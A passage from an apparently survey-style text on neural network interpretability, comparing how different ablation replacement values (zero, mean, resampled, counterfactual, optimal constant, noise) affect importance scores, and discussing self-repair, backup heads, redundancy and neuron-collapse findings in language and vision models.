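To ablate a neuron, a researcher replaces its activation with another number. The choice of number affects every keep-only and removal score, because both M with the set ablated and $M(\text{none})$, the value with all the candidates ablated, depend on it. Suppose M is 5 in the intact network, and two replacement methods both give 0.5 when a certain set is ablated. With the first method, ablating all the candidates also gives 0.5, so the set's removal score is (0.5 − 0.5)/(5 − 0.5) = 0. With the second, ablating all the candidates gives −4, as can happen when the replacement values come from an input with the opposite answer, so the removal score is (0.5 + 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.5. Scores from papers that used different replacements are therefore hard to compare.

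### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value, which may itself carry information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones. Setting it to 0 after "The parents" signals a singular subject to later layers rather than hiding the subject's grammatical number from them.

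Other neurons may still indicate a plural, so later layers receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Training has not shaped the network's response to such combinations, which researchers call out of distribution, so the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to what the removed neuron normally does.

Someone measuring how much a prediction depended on a neuron wants to see only the effect of deleting the neuron's information. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, so that none of the original information survives. Zero, the mean and a value from a random input all qualify, but a value from a counterfactual input or the original value with noise added does not, because it still depends on the input.

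### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation removes an MLP neuron's whole contribution, which is equivalent to deleting the neuron from the model. It also requires no reference data.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for a neuron's activation. An activation can be written as an average plus a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes for attention heads. A neuron whose activation stays between 3.9 and 4.1 on all text carries almost no information about any particular input, but zeroing it still shifts the residual stream by about four times its output vector. Later layers may have come to rely on that constant contribution.

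Replacing a neuron's activation with zero has nearly the same effect as replacing it with its average when that average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods in seven language models to ablate the 1 percent of units most involved in each of a range of grammatical phenomena. In five models, the average activations were tiny, and the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages were clearly different from zero.

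Mean ablation tests whether the prediction depends on the difference between a neuron's activation and its mean over the reference set. If every reference prompt has a plural subject, the plural neuron's mean is about 4. Replacing its activation with 4 after "The parents" changes nothing, so the neuron appears not to matter. The reference set should therefore include inputs with different answers.

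A mean can also be a value that the neuron rarely takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found units with two common values, neither zero, so the mean can fall between them. They proposed peak ablation, which replaces a unit's value with its most common one. Their units are single dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons. When they ablated a random half of these units in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 with peak values, 49.7 with means and 48.0 with zeros. In an image transformer, the differences between the three methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

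### Values from another input

Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. The neuron really does produce each copied value, but no single input may be able to produce the resulting combination of copied and original activations. For example, if the copied activations come from a legal contract and the rest come from a children's story, later layers receive conflicting information about the text.

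Resampling also moves activations further than mean ablation does. If a neuron's activation has variance $\sigma^2$, replacing it with the mean gives an average squared change of $\sigma^2$. Replacing it with an independent draw from the same distribution gives $2\sigma^2$, because both the old value and the new one vary. The root-mean-square change is therefore about 1.4 times as large.

In the experiment on Mistral, resampling cut accuracy to between 18 and 27 percent, far lower than the other methods did. Pochinkov and colleagues copied the replacement values from inputs made of random characters, random tokens or text written by another model. The strangeness of the inputs can't fully explain the drop, because the written text did the most damage of the three in Mistral, though it did the least in the smaller model OPT. Resampling thus measures how well the prediction withstands wrong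 information from the ablated neurons, and the result depends on where that information comes from.

Copying from a counterfactual input is more controlled. The researcher runs the model on "The parent" and copies the chosen neurons' activations into the run on "The parents". This tests whether the difference between the two inputs affects the answer through these neurons. Most of the text is the same in both runs, so the copied values rarely conflict with the rest of the network. Li and Janson therefore think this may be the best of the older methods at isolating the effect of deletion, provided a good pair of inputs exists.

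Such pairs are often hard to construct, partly because the two texts usually need to match token by token except at the point of interest. As with a counterfactual baseline, a neuron that has the same activation on both prompts seems to do nothing, even if it is essential to both. Where the activations differ, the replacement is misleading because it pushes the model towards the other answer. A large drop then shows that the neurons can carry the wrong answer to the output, but it doesn't show that the model fails without them.

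### The best constant

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant harms the model least on average:

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\, a_j \leftarrow v),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's original prediction, $D$ is the set of prompts for the task and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the prediction has changed. The method measures how well the model could do without any information from this neuron.

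No total ablation can do less damage than the constant $v^*$. If a method draws its replacement at random, without regard to the input, its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them. If zero does more damage than $v^*$, the excess must be spoofing, because neither value carries any information about the input.

By this measure, spoofing accounts for much of the damage from the standard methods. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 18 percent of the loss from resampling and 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked the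 components most similarly to counterfactual replacement, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

These components output whole vectors, so the search had dozens or hundreds of numbers to adjust. A single neuron has only one, which may leave less room to improve on the mean. The search also takes computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, finds each component's value in advance. It starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent per component, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves. The values that work best when neurons are ablated one at a time may not be best when many are ablated together.

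The best constant can also preserve the information that removing the neuron was meant to delete. If nine out of ten prompts have plural subjects, the best constant for a neuron that tracks plurals will be close to its plural value. The loss will then be small, even though the neuron distinguishes the tenth prompt from the others. As with mean ablation, the prompts need to vary in whatever the neuron is supposed to track.

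### Added noise

Another method adds a random number to the neuron's activation. Li and Janson class this as partial ablation, since the result still depends on the original value. If the plural neuron is at 4 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, later layers can usually distinguish the two cases. With a standard deviation of 10 they usually can't, but the neuron will often take values such as −12 that it may never produce without the noise. A fall in M then reflects both the lost information and the effect of extreme values. Noise is better suited to measuring how precise a neuron's activation has to be, for instance before an engineer stores the model at lower numerical precision.

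### Retraining after removal

All of these methods give a fixed network values that may be unlike those it was trained on. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is an older remedy developed for input pixels. Researchers replace the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest with an uninformative value, in both the training and test images, and then train a new network on the altered images. The replacements in the test images are therefore familiar to the new network. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the replaced pixels held information that the remaining ones could not supply.

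The retrained network's accuracy depends on the data and what a network could learn from it. Suppose the original network recognised ski resorts only by their snow. If we removed the snow and retrained, the new network could learn to recognise chairlifts and do just as well, and we would conclude that snow had not mattered. The same would happen with neurons, because retraining lets the remaining ones compensate for those removed. Retraining is the right test for an engineer who plans to prune a network and then retrain it, but it can't show which neurons the original network used.

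A milder remedy, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs before testing an explanation on it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *ICE* that this requires access to the weights and a new round of training for each dataset.

They instead compared two replacements without retraining, again for parts of the input. They kept the 20 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples. They then measured how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random ones. When a Llama-3.2 model judged whether one sentence follows from another, tokens chosen by attention beat random ones 86 percent of the time with deletion but only 43 percent with replacement text. For the same model on long film reviews, the rate rose from 71 percent with deletion to 92 percent with replacement text.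 The median gap on short texts was only 1.7 percentage points, but some gaps are large enough that an explanation that passes the test with one replacement may fail with another.

### Replacement as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale. Let a neuron's activation be $a$ on the input and $a'$ on its counterfactual, with midpoint $c = (a + a')/2$. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

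$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(c - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged ($v = a$), and a dose of −1 replaces its value with the counterfactual one. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, which favours neither answer.

Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false version of it. The midpoint is 3, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3. Zeroing the neuron therefore reverses its signal about whether the statement is true and makes that signal three times as strong, instead of deleting it.

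If M is the logit of "True" minus that of "False", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to M, zeroing the neuron lowers M by 2. Replacing its activation with the counterfactual value lowers M by 1, and replacing it with the neutral midpoint lowers M by 0.5. The drop of 2 correctly measures everything the neuron adds to M on this input, but it is four times the 0.5 that the neuron's signal about truth contributes.

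On the false statement, $a$ is 2 and $a'$ is 4, so zeroing the same neuron gives a dose of +3 and shifts the model's output toward the correct answer, "False". If M is redefined for this statement as the logit of "False" minus that of "True", it rises by 1. The average change over the two statements is (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, the same as with the midpoint. Averaging a logit difference over both members of each pair therefore removes the distortion when effects are proportional to the activation. Averaging accuracy may not remove it, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips.

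Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if half the reference statements are true and half are false. More generally, if a share $q$ of the reference set belongs to the same class as the input, the average dose is $2q - 1$. If the whole reference set belongs to that class, the average dose is +1 and the ablation removes nothing on average, as happened with the plural neuron. Even with a balanced set, individual pairs can receive extreme doses. If the activations are 3.5 and 3.3 and the mean is 3, the dose is 2(3.4 − 3)/(3.3 − 3.5) = −4. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives a dose of roughly +1 or roughly −1 with equal probability.

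They acknowledge that the formula only re-expresses a replacement value in other units. Its usefulness depends on whether equal doses have comparable effects. They tested this in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged simple factual statements. Setting one neuron in Llama-3-8B to its counterfactual value, a dose of −1, removed 53 percent of the model's combined preference for the right answers. Later components that counteract or reinforce the ablated neuron responded almost linearly to doses between +1 and −1, but their response levelled off beyond −1. Dividing the effect of a dose of −3 by three therefore doesn't give the effect of a dose of −1.

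The scale requires a counterfactual for every input and a task with two answers. If the task has three or more answers, no single dose applies to every later component. When the scale does apply, a researcher can compute the dose using only the activations on each input and its counterfactual, and so check before running an ablation whether it will remove a signal or reverse it.

### Is it the content or the size of the change?

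Any replacement changes the network's internal state by some amount, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to every change of that size, regardless of what was removed. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this on image networks in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removing whole blocks rather than neurons. In MambaVision, some blocks use attention and others use Mamba, an alternative that processes the parts of an image in sequence.

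Mean ablation replaces a block's output vector $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$, a change of $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$. A control instead adds a copy of $\Delta$ with its entries, or channels, shuffled. The shuffled change has the same length and is added at the same place, but its direction is unrelated to what the block computed. If the real ablation lowers accuracy more than the shuffled one, the drop depends on the block's content as well as the size of the change.

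In the smallest MambaVision, ablation and the shuffled change lowered accuracy on 50,000 photographs by almost the same amount, with a difference of less than 0.05 percentage points when averaged over the 12 blocks. The largest drop from ablation was 1.13 points, at a block where the shuffled change caused a drop of 1.29 points. A standard analysis would rank that block as the most important, but the network seems to be sensitive to disruption there, and the block's score is weak evidence of what it computes.

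The test can detect content where there is more of it. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer that uses only attention, real ablations reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. But shuffling can itself be disruptive. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it reduced performance by 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation, perhaps because shuffling moved large changes into channels that normally have low activity. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels, which preserves the size of the change in each channel, gave the same overall result for MambaVision.

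The networks differ partly because a single ablation does less damage in MambaVision, an average of 0.34 points against 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated the ratio of the content effects to the total damage, which was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. MambaVision's low ratio is not unusual, though, since Swin-T, another attention-only network, had a ratio of 0.24.

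Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision together, however, caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Across three sizes of the network and both types of block, removing a whole type caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the corresponding sum. Shuffling the changes of several blocks together also caused a loss larger than the sum, but only 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when the shuffle preserved how the blocks' changes lined up. The content of the blocks therefore matters, but other blocks of the same type can largely compensate for the loss of one.

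The figures can't be transferred to neurons, because a block's output combines the contributions of many neurons. A single neuron has no channels to shuffle, but the control could be adapted to a set of neurons. Ablating the set changes the residual stream by a vector, and a researcher could instead add a shuffled version of that vector. This would control for the size of the change, whereas matched random controls equalise only the number of neurons. It would also have given Korznikov and colleagues a harder test than zeroing random neurons that were mostly inactive.

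### When the choice leaves the conclusion intact

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tests whether tasks of the same kind use the same neurons. It covers 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest attribution scores, ablated them while the model did a different task, and measured how far accuracy fell. They repeated this in Qwen2.5-32B with three kinds of replacement. Each table cell gives the average drop in percentage points, first for other tasks in the same domain and then for tasks in the other domains.

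| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Ablation did more harm within the domain than outside it, in every domain and with every replacement. The paper's main conclusion, that different kinds of task rely on largely different neurons, therefore doesn't depend on which replacement is used.

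The sizes of the accuracy drops depend on the replacement values. For physical reasoning, counterfactual values lowered accuracy eight times as much as means did. If neurons count as important only when removing them lowers accuracy by at least 10 points, three domains pass with counterfactual values and none pass with means or zeros. The order of the domains also changes, with formal reasoning dropping most under means and language under zeros. The way the neurons were selected probably also favours the counterfactual method, because the attribution scores estimate the effect of swapping in counterfactual values.

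Comparisons between sets are thus likely to be more robust than claims about how much of a prediction a set explains. A researcher who reports a single percentage also has to specify the replacement.

### Which replacement suits which claim

| Claim about the neurons | Suitable replacement | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can delete them from the model | Zero | Tasks other than the one used for selection |
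| They make the model prefer this answer to that one | Value from a counterfactual input | That the pair differs only in what decides the answer |
| The model needs what they carry about the input | Best constant, or the mean if computation is limited | That the reference inputs have varied answers |
| The prediction holds even if they carry information from an unrelated input | Value from a random input | Several random draws, from a stated source |
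| The prediction doesn't need their exact values | Added noise | Several noise levels |

An engineer who plans to delete a neuron needs to know whether removing it disrupts later layers, because the pruned model will have the same problem. Spoofing is therefore not an error in a test for pruning. But for an auditor who wants to know what information led to a prediction, the harm from setting a neuron to an unnatural zero could make an irrelevant neuron look responsible.

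The choice of replacement value matters more for keep-only tests than for removal tests, because a keep-only test may replace hundreds of thousands of activations at once. Setting them all to zero can remove constant contributions that every prediction relies on, so a set that carries the answer may fail the test. Replacing them with their mean values preserves those contributions. Using their values from a counterfactual input also preserves whatever that input shares with the original, which makes the test easier to pass. Passing then shows only that the set is enough to change the counterfactual's answer to the original one, given what the two inputs share.

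## When removal gives the wrong answer

Even with a suitable replacement value, removing a neuron can give a misleading result. Removing a neuron that contributes much of the answer may do little damage, because later parts of the network can compensate. Removing neurons one at a time may not show what happens when they are removed together. Removing a neuron can also destroy a prediction because it disrupts everything the model does.

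### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example of removal having a surprisingly small effect involves attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In 2023 Kevin Wang and others traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit of the right name minus that of the other fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The drop was small partly because eight other heads, the backup name movers, raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

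Later in 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar recoveries between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied such recoveries, now called self-repair, more systematically. They attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, which magnifies whatever is left when an ablation shrinks the residual stream, and part to late-layer neurons that normally oppose a head's output but do so less once the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

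### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is only one mechanism and that it already operates in the intact model. Their evidence comes from the same true-or-false task they used to test their dose scale, where M is the logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. They call the neurons that account for most of the verdict the core. In Llama-3-8B, the core is a single neuron, and setting it to its counterfactual value removed 53 percent of the model's preference for the right verdicts. In Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the core is a pair of neurons, and setting both to their counterfactual values removed 53.9, 54.9 and 56.6 percent, respectively.

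Next they collected units whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", choosing them from the weights alone before running any ablation. The collection includes MLP neurons and comparable directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks. The core can affect 81 of these units.

To measure what such a unit contributes, they set the core to a dose between +1 (unchanged) and −1 (its counterfactual value). They then replaced the unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement and recorded how far M fell. A positive contribution means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Over this range of doses, the contribution of unit $r$ is close to a straight line:

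$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and the gain $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of these, which means they counteract the core. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights, and they call the other 16, which pass the core's signal on, relays.

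One counterweight is a neuron in Mistral's last layer that promotes the word "false". Its own term and its gain are both about −0.4, so the line gives a contribution of −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 when the core is neutral and 0 when the core is reversed. On true statements, the measured contribution was −0.77 in the intact model and +0.02 with the core reversed. Someone who measured only these two states would see the contribution rise by about 0.8 and might conclude that the neuron had begun compensating for the damage to the core. The intermediate values show that the neuron already opposed the core in the intact model, and opposed it less as the core's signal weakened.

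A backup that stayed inactive until the core failed would produce a different curve, flat at first and then rising. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The predictions were off by a median of 9 percent of each unit's range. However, a slightly curved line predicted these points better than a straight one, so the test supports a gradual response more than it supports the exact formula.

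The weights are further evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. The more closely the core's output vector aligns with a unit's input weights, the larger the unit's gain tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But alignment predicts a unit's effect in the intact model about as well, so the relationship is not specific to the gain. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in contribution in the three strongest counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked. However, swapping in a counterfactual value does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, and they warn that normalisation can matter more when an ablation deletes a neuron's output.

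The main experiments cover one task at a single token, using units the researchers chose for their legible vocabulary. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore doesn't apply to neurons in general. The researchers also tested the formula on GPT-2 small's name-copying heads, which others had identified. Two of the name movers can affect ten later heads. Seven of these followed the formula, all as counterweights, and five of the seven were backup name movers. An eighth head had a curved response, but it became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled another head that was relaying the core's signal to it.

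### A fixed rule that looks like repair

A standing response can make a core neuron look less important than it is. In a made-up network, the core neuron adds 5 to M. A later neuron adds 3, minus 0.4 for every unit the core neuron adds, so it adds 1 when the network is intact.

| Run | Core adds | Later neuron adds | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Core ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Later neuron ablated | 5 | 0 | 5 |
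| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Core ablated, later neuron held at its intact value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating the core lowers M by 3, although the core adds 5 to it. Ablating the later neuron lowers M by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 6, more than 3 and 1 combined. These results are the usual signs of self-repair, but nothing in the network has switched on. The later neuron follows the same rule in every run where it is active.

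Both 3 and 5 are correct measurements of the core neuron, but they have different uses. An engineer who plans to delete the neuron needs the 3, because the later neuron will also respond in the edited model. The 5, in the last row, measures how much the core neuron itself adds to the answer, because the later neuron is held at its intact value and can't respond. If the drop is much larger with later components held fixed than with them free, their response is making up for part of the core's lost contribution.

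### Removing suspected backups together

Holding components fixed or ablating them jointly requires knowing which ones to choose. Gong and colleagues search for them by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a given set $S$. They rank the candidates by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ removed} - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ in the intact model}$$

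In the made-up network, the later neuron's effect grows from 1 to 3 when the core is removed, so its growth is 2. Subtracting the first effect from the second excludes components that matter equally with and without the core. Gong and colleagues measure an effect without specifying a right answer by taking the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each token by its original probability. A shift that changes every logit by the same amount therefore counts as zero.

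Measurements of individual components in the intact model provably can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. In the hand-worked example, the backup $D$ seems as idle as $A$ until $C$ is removed.

On GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as $S$, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. Using the effect after removal without the subtraction gave 76 percent, and the best score computed in the intact model gave 67 percent. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

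Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to M and in the overall change to the output. With these sets as $S$, the documented backups ranked above other heads only 40 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The backups found by removing the name movers were therefore specific to those heads.

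They also tested whether the top-ranked heads produced the recovery. After ablating the name movers, they held selected heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. Holding the eight documented backups lowered M by a further 0.57, and holding the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation between runs. The larger drop from the method's top eight may mean that the documented list omits some heads that contribute to the recovery.

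The evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the correlation between a head's growth and the recovery it carried was positive in 11 but averaged only about 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next-strongest heads of the same kind in only five of the eight.

Testing individual neurons with two ablations per candidate would take more than 900,000 runs per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. A gradient approximation may be enough. Gong and colleagues computed gradient-based scores before and after removing the name movers, then ranked heads by the change. This identified the backups almost as well as full ablation did. A researcher could shortlist neurons this way and ablate only those. Determining whether a component switches on or follows a fixed rule still requires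 intermediate doses of ablation, because this method compares only two states.

### When every swap works and no ablation does

Redundancy can hide a neuron's importance even when no other neuron responds to the ablation. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) constructs a family of examples where copying any single activation from another input changes the answer, but ablating any single component does not.

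In an example with three neurons from this family, M is the sum of their activations plus 0.5, and the network outputs "yes" if M is positive and "no" if it is negative. On one input, each activation is 1, so M is 3.5 and the output is "yes". On the other, each activation is −0.5, so M is −1 and the output is "no".

Copying one neuron's activation from the "yes" input into the "no" run raises M by 1.5, to 0.5, and flips the answer. Setting the same neuron to zero raises M by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the answer stays "no". This holds for each of the three neurons, so any one of them can change the answer even though the answer doesn't depend on any one alone. Zeroing all three raises M to 0.5 and flips the answer, which shows that the answer depends on the group. Ablating the neurons one at a time would not show this.

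Zeroing and swapping give different results for the same reason that scores with a zero baseline differ from scores with a counterfactual baseline. Khemais proves that neither effect limits the size of the other. Here zero is a third of the way from −0.5 to 1, so zeroing a neuron changes it a third as much as the swap does.

Khemais found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Copying in one site's activation from the other input moved the output further than switching to that input did, but ablating the site from the weights left most of the relevant answers correct. A large effect from copying and a small effect from ablation are therefore not enough to show self-repair. The theory assumes that ablating one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. Khemais also shows that this assumption fails in a real transformer, where ablating an attention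 head generally changes what the MLP block in the same layer computes.

### An answer that is already in the text

A removal can also show little effect because M can barely change. This happens easily with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, two trained specifically for reasoning and two ordinary chat models. Mishra scored each attention head by how much ablating it increased the model's loss on chosen tokens, meaning how much less probable those tokens became.

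A removal test that scores the final answer can make a head seem useless even when the model needs it for its reasoning. The prompt includes the chain of thought that the intact model wrote, which usually states the answer before the model gives it formally. With that text in the prompt, the loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so the model assigned them a probability close to 1. Without it, the loss was 1.2 to 1.7 higher.

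This error has practical consequences. Mishra deleted the 40 heads, out of 336, that scored lowest for importance in a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 27.6 points lower when the scores came from answer tokens instead of reasoning tokens, and the difference was 32.2 points in a chat model of the same size. Results for larger models varied too much between runs to be conclusive. A researcher can detect the problem by checking the loss on the scored tokens before any ablation, and can avoid it by scoring the reasoning itself or having the ablated model write a new chain of thought.

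### Single effects that do not add up

Mishra also ablated MLP neurons in the small DeepSeek model, which has 250,880 of them, and measured the loss on the reasoning tokens. Ablating a single neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024. To estimate the smallest effect the experiment could detect, Mishra made a sham change no larger than a rounding error. This moved the loss by 0.0001, about four times the median, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect of ablating a typical neuron from numerical noise.

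Mishra tested whether the effects were repeatable by ranking neurons separately on each half of the texts. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, and 0.78 for groups of 100. It stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Mishra concludes that importance for reasoning becomes measurable only at groups of about 100 neurons.

Adding up the single effects didn't predict the group effects either. Ablating a whole group of 100 neurons increased the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of the members' individual effects was negative in all 50, which would mean a lower loss. The group effect was also typically about a tenth as large as the sum.

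Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. That may be right, but the sums consist mostly of measurements below the noise floor, and all 50 are negative, which is suspicious. A shared bias of −0.00002 per neuron, far too small to notice in one measurement, would add up to −0.002 over a group of 100. The gradient-based scores that Mishra used for single neurons had also failed a check against real ablations, correlating at 0.65 with their effects. The experiment gives good reason not to add up tiny single-neuron effects, but it is weaker evidence of cancellation inside the network.

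Cancellation does occur in real models. In the true-or-false task, the counterweights oppose the verdict that the core supports. Ahmad and colleagues also cite a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times those supporting it. The model can still predict that token if the scores of other tokens are lowered even more. When large opposing contributions nearly cancel, removing one neuron can raise or lower M, depending on which others remain.

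The neuron that accounts for half of a verdict in Llama-3-8B is exceptional, so it doesn't contradict Mishra's finding that the median neuron in a smaller model has no measurable effect. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because the activations of these neurons separated true statements from false ones most sharply. A ranking of all neurons can be mostly noise even if a few at the top are perfectly repeatable, because those few hardly affect the correlation.

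The metrics differ too. Ahmad and colleagues measured a logit difference at the one token that contains the model's verdict. Mishra averaged the loss over a long stretch of reasoning, where many tokens may not depend on any particular neuron. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Mishra's neuron results come from a single model family, so 100 neurons isn't a universal minimum. A claim about one neuron can be sound if its effect clearly exceeds that of a sham change and appears again on new inputs.

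### Neurons that the whole model depends on

A large, repeatable effect can also mislead. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for small sets of neurons whose removal breaks a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of ten kinds of object, with the prompt "Describe the object in this image". They ranked its neurons by how strongly they fired, then switched them off, starting with the strongest, while the model described new photographs.

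Removing five neurons was enough to break the model. With photographs of dogs, its perplexity on the intact model's descriptions rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. The broken model produced only empty or repetitive output. Removing five randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

Removing these five neurons broke the model for all ten kinds of object, from cats to sofas, and even for text with no image. Three of the neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, near the two ends of the language model. They would pass a removal test, even one with a random control, as an explanation of why the model recognised a dog, but only because the model needs them to write anything at all.

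The text an ablated model produces can show whether the model lost specific information or its general ability to write. When Lu and colleagues ablated units in the parts of the model that process images, its descriptions stopped matching the pictures, but perplexity rose only severalfold. The model had lost information about the image but could still write. In LLaVA, this required ablating 61 to 97 percent of the units in the component that passes image features to the language model. A researcher should therefore read the ablated model's output as well as measure M, and run the same ablation on unrelated prompts.

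The collapse doesn't show whether the five neurons carry any information about the input. Ranking by activation favours neurons that fire strongly on every input, and later layers may rely on their constant output. If the model worked normally under mean ablation, the collapse would have come from removing that constant, not from losing information about the particular image.

The number of neurons needed also varies. In InstructBLIP, which is about the same size as LLaVA, the collapse required removing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. Lu and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but they ranked InstructBLIP's neurons by activation times gradient and LLaVA's by activation alone. InstructBLIP's count would also be higher if its ranking placed the most sensitive neurons lower. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the sets they found may not be the smallest.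 They also report that removing four "neurons" can break LLaVA, but these are coordinates of an MLP block's output, each of which combines contributions from all 11,008 neurons in its layer.

Random controls can include such units by chance. In a preliminary test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Mishra ablated three random early-layer heads, one at a time. Two of the ablations made little difference to accuracy on mathematics problems, but the third lowered it by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from so few heads, but the result shows why a control needs many random draws and why researchers should report the spread as well as the average.

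Ranking neurons by the damage their removal causes tends to favour those that the model uses for many things. Mishra ranked neurons by their raw importance for reasoning, and separately by how much that importance exceeded their importance for matched text without reasoning. Ablating the top 1 percent by raw importance raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the top 1 percent by the difference, so the neurons whose removal most harmed reasoning were not the ones that seemed most specific to it.

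## How far a neuron's activation shows that it matters

Reading activations takes far less computation than ablation, so it would save a lot of work if the neurons that fire most strongly or most selectively were also the ones that predictions depend on. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different versions of this claim.

### Class-selective neurons in image networks

In 2018, Ari Morcos and others tested whether an image network depends most on neurons that respond to a single class of image. They measured a neuron's class selectivity by comparing its mean activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean activation on all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

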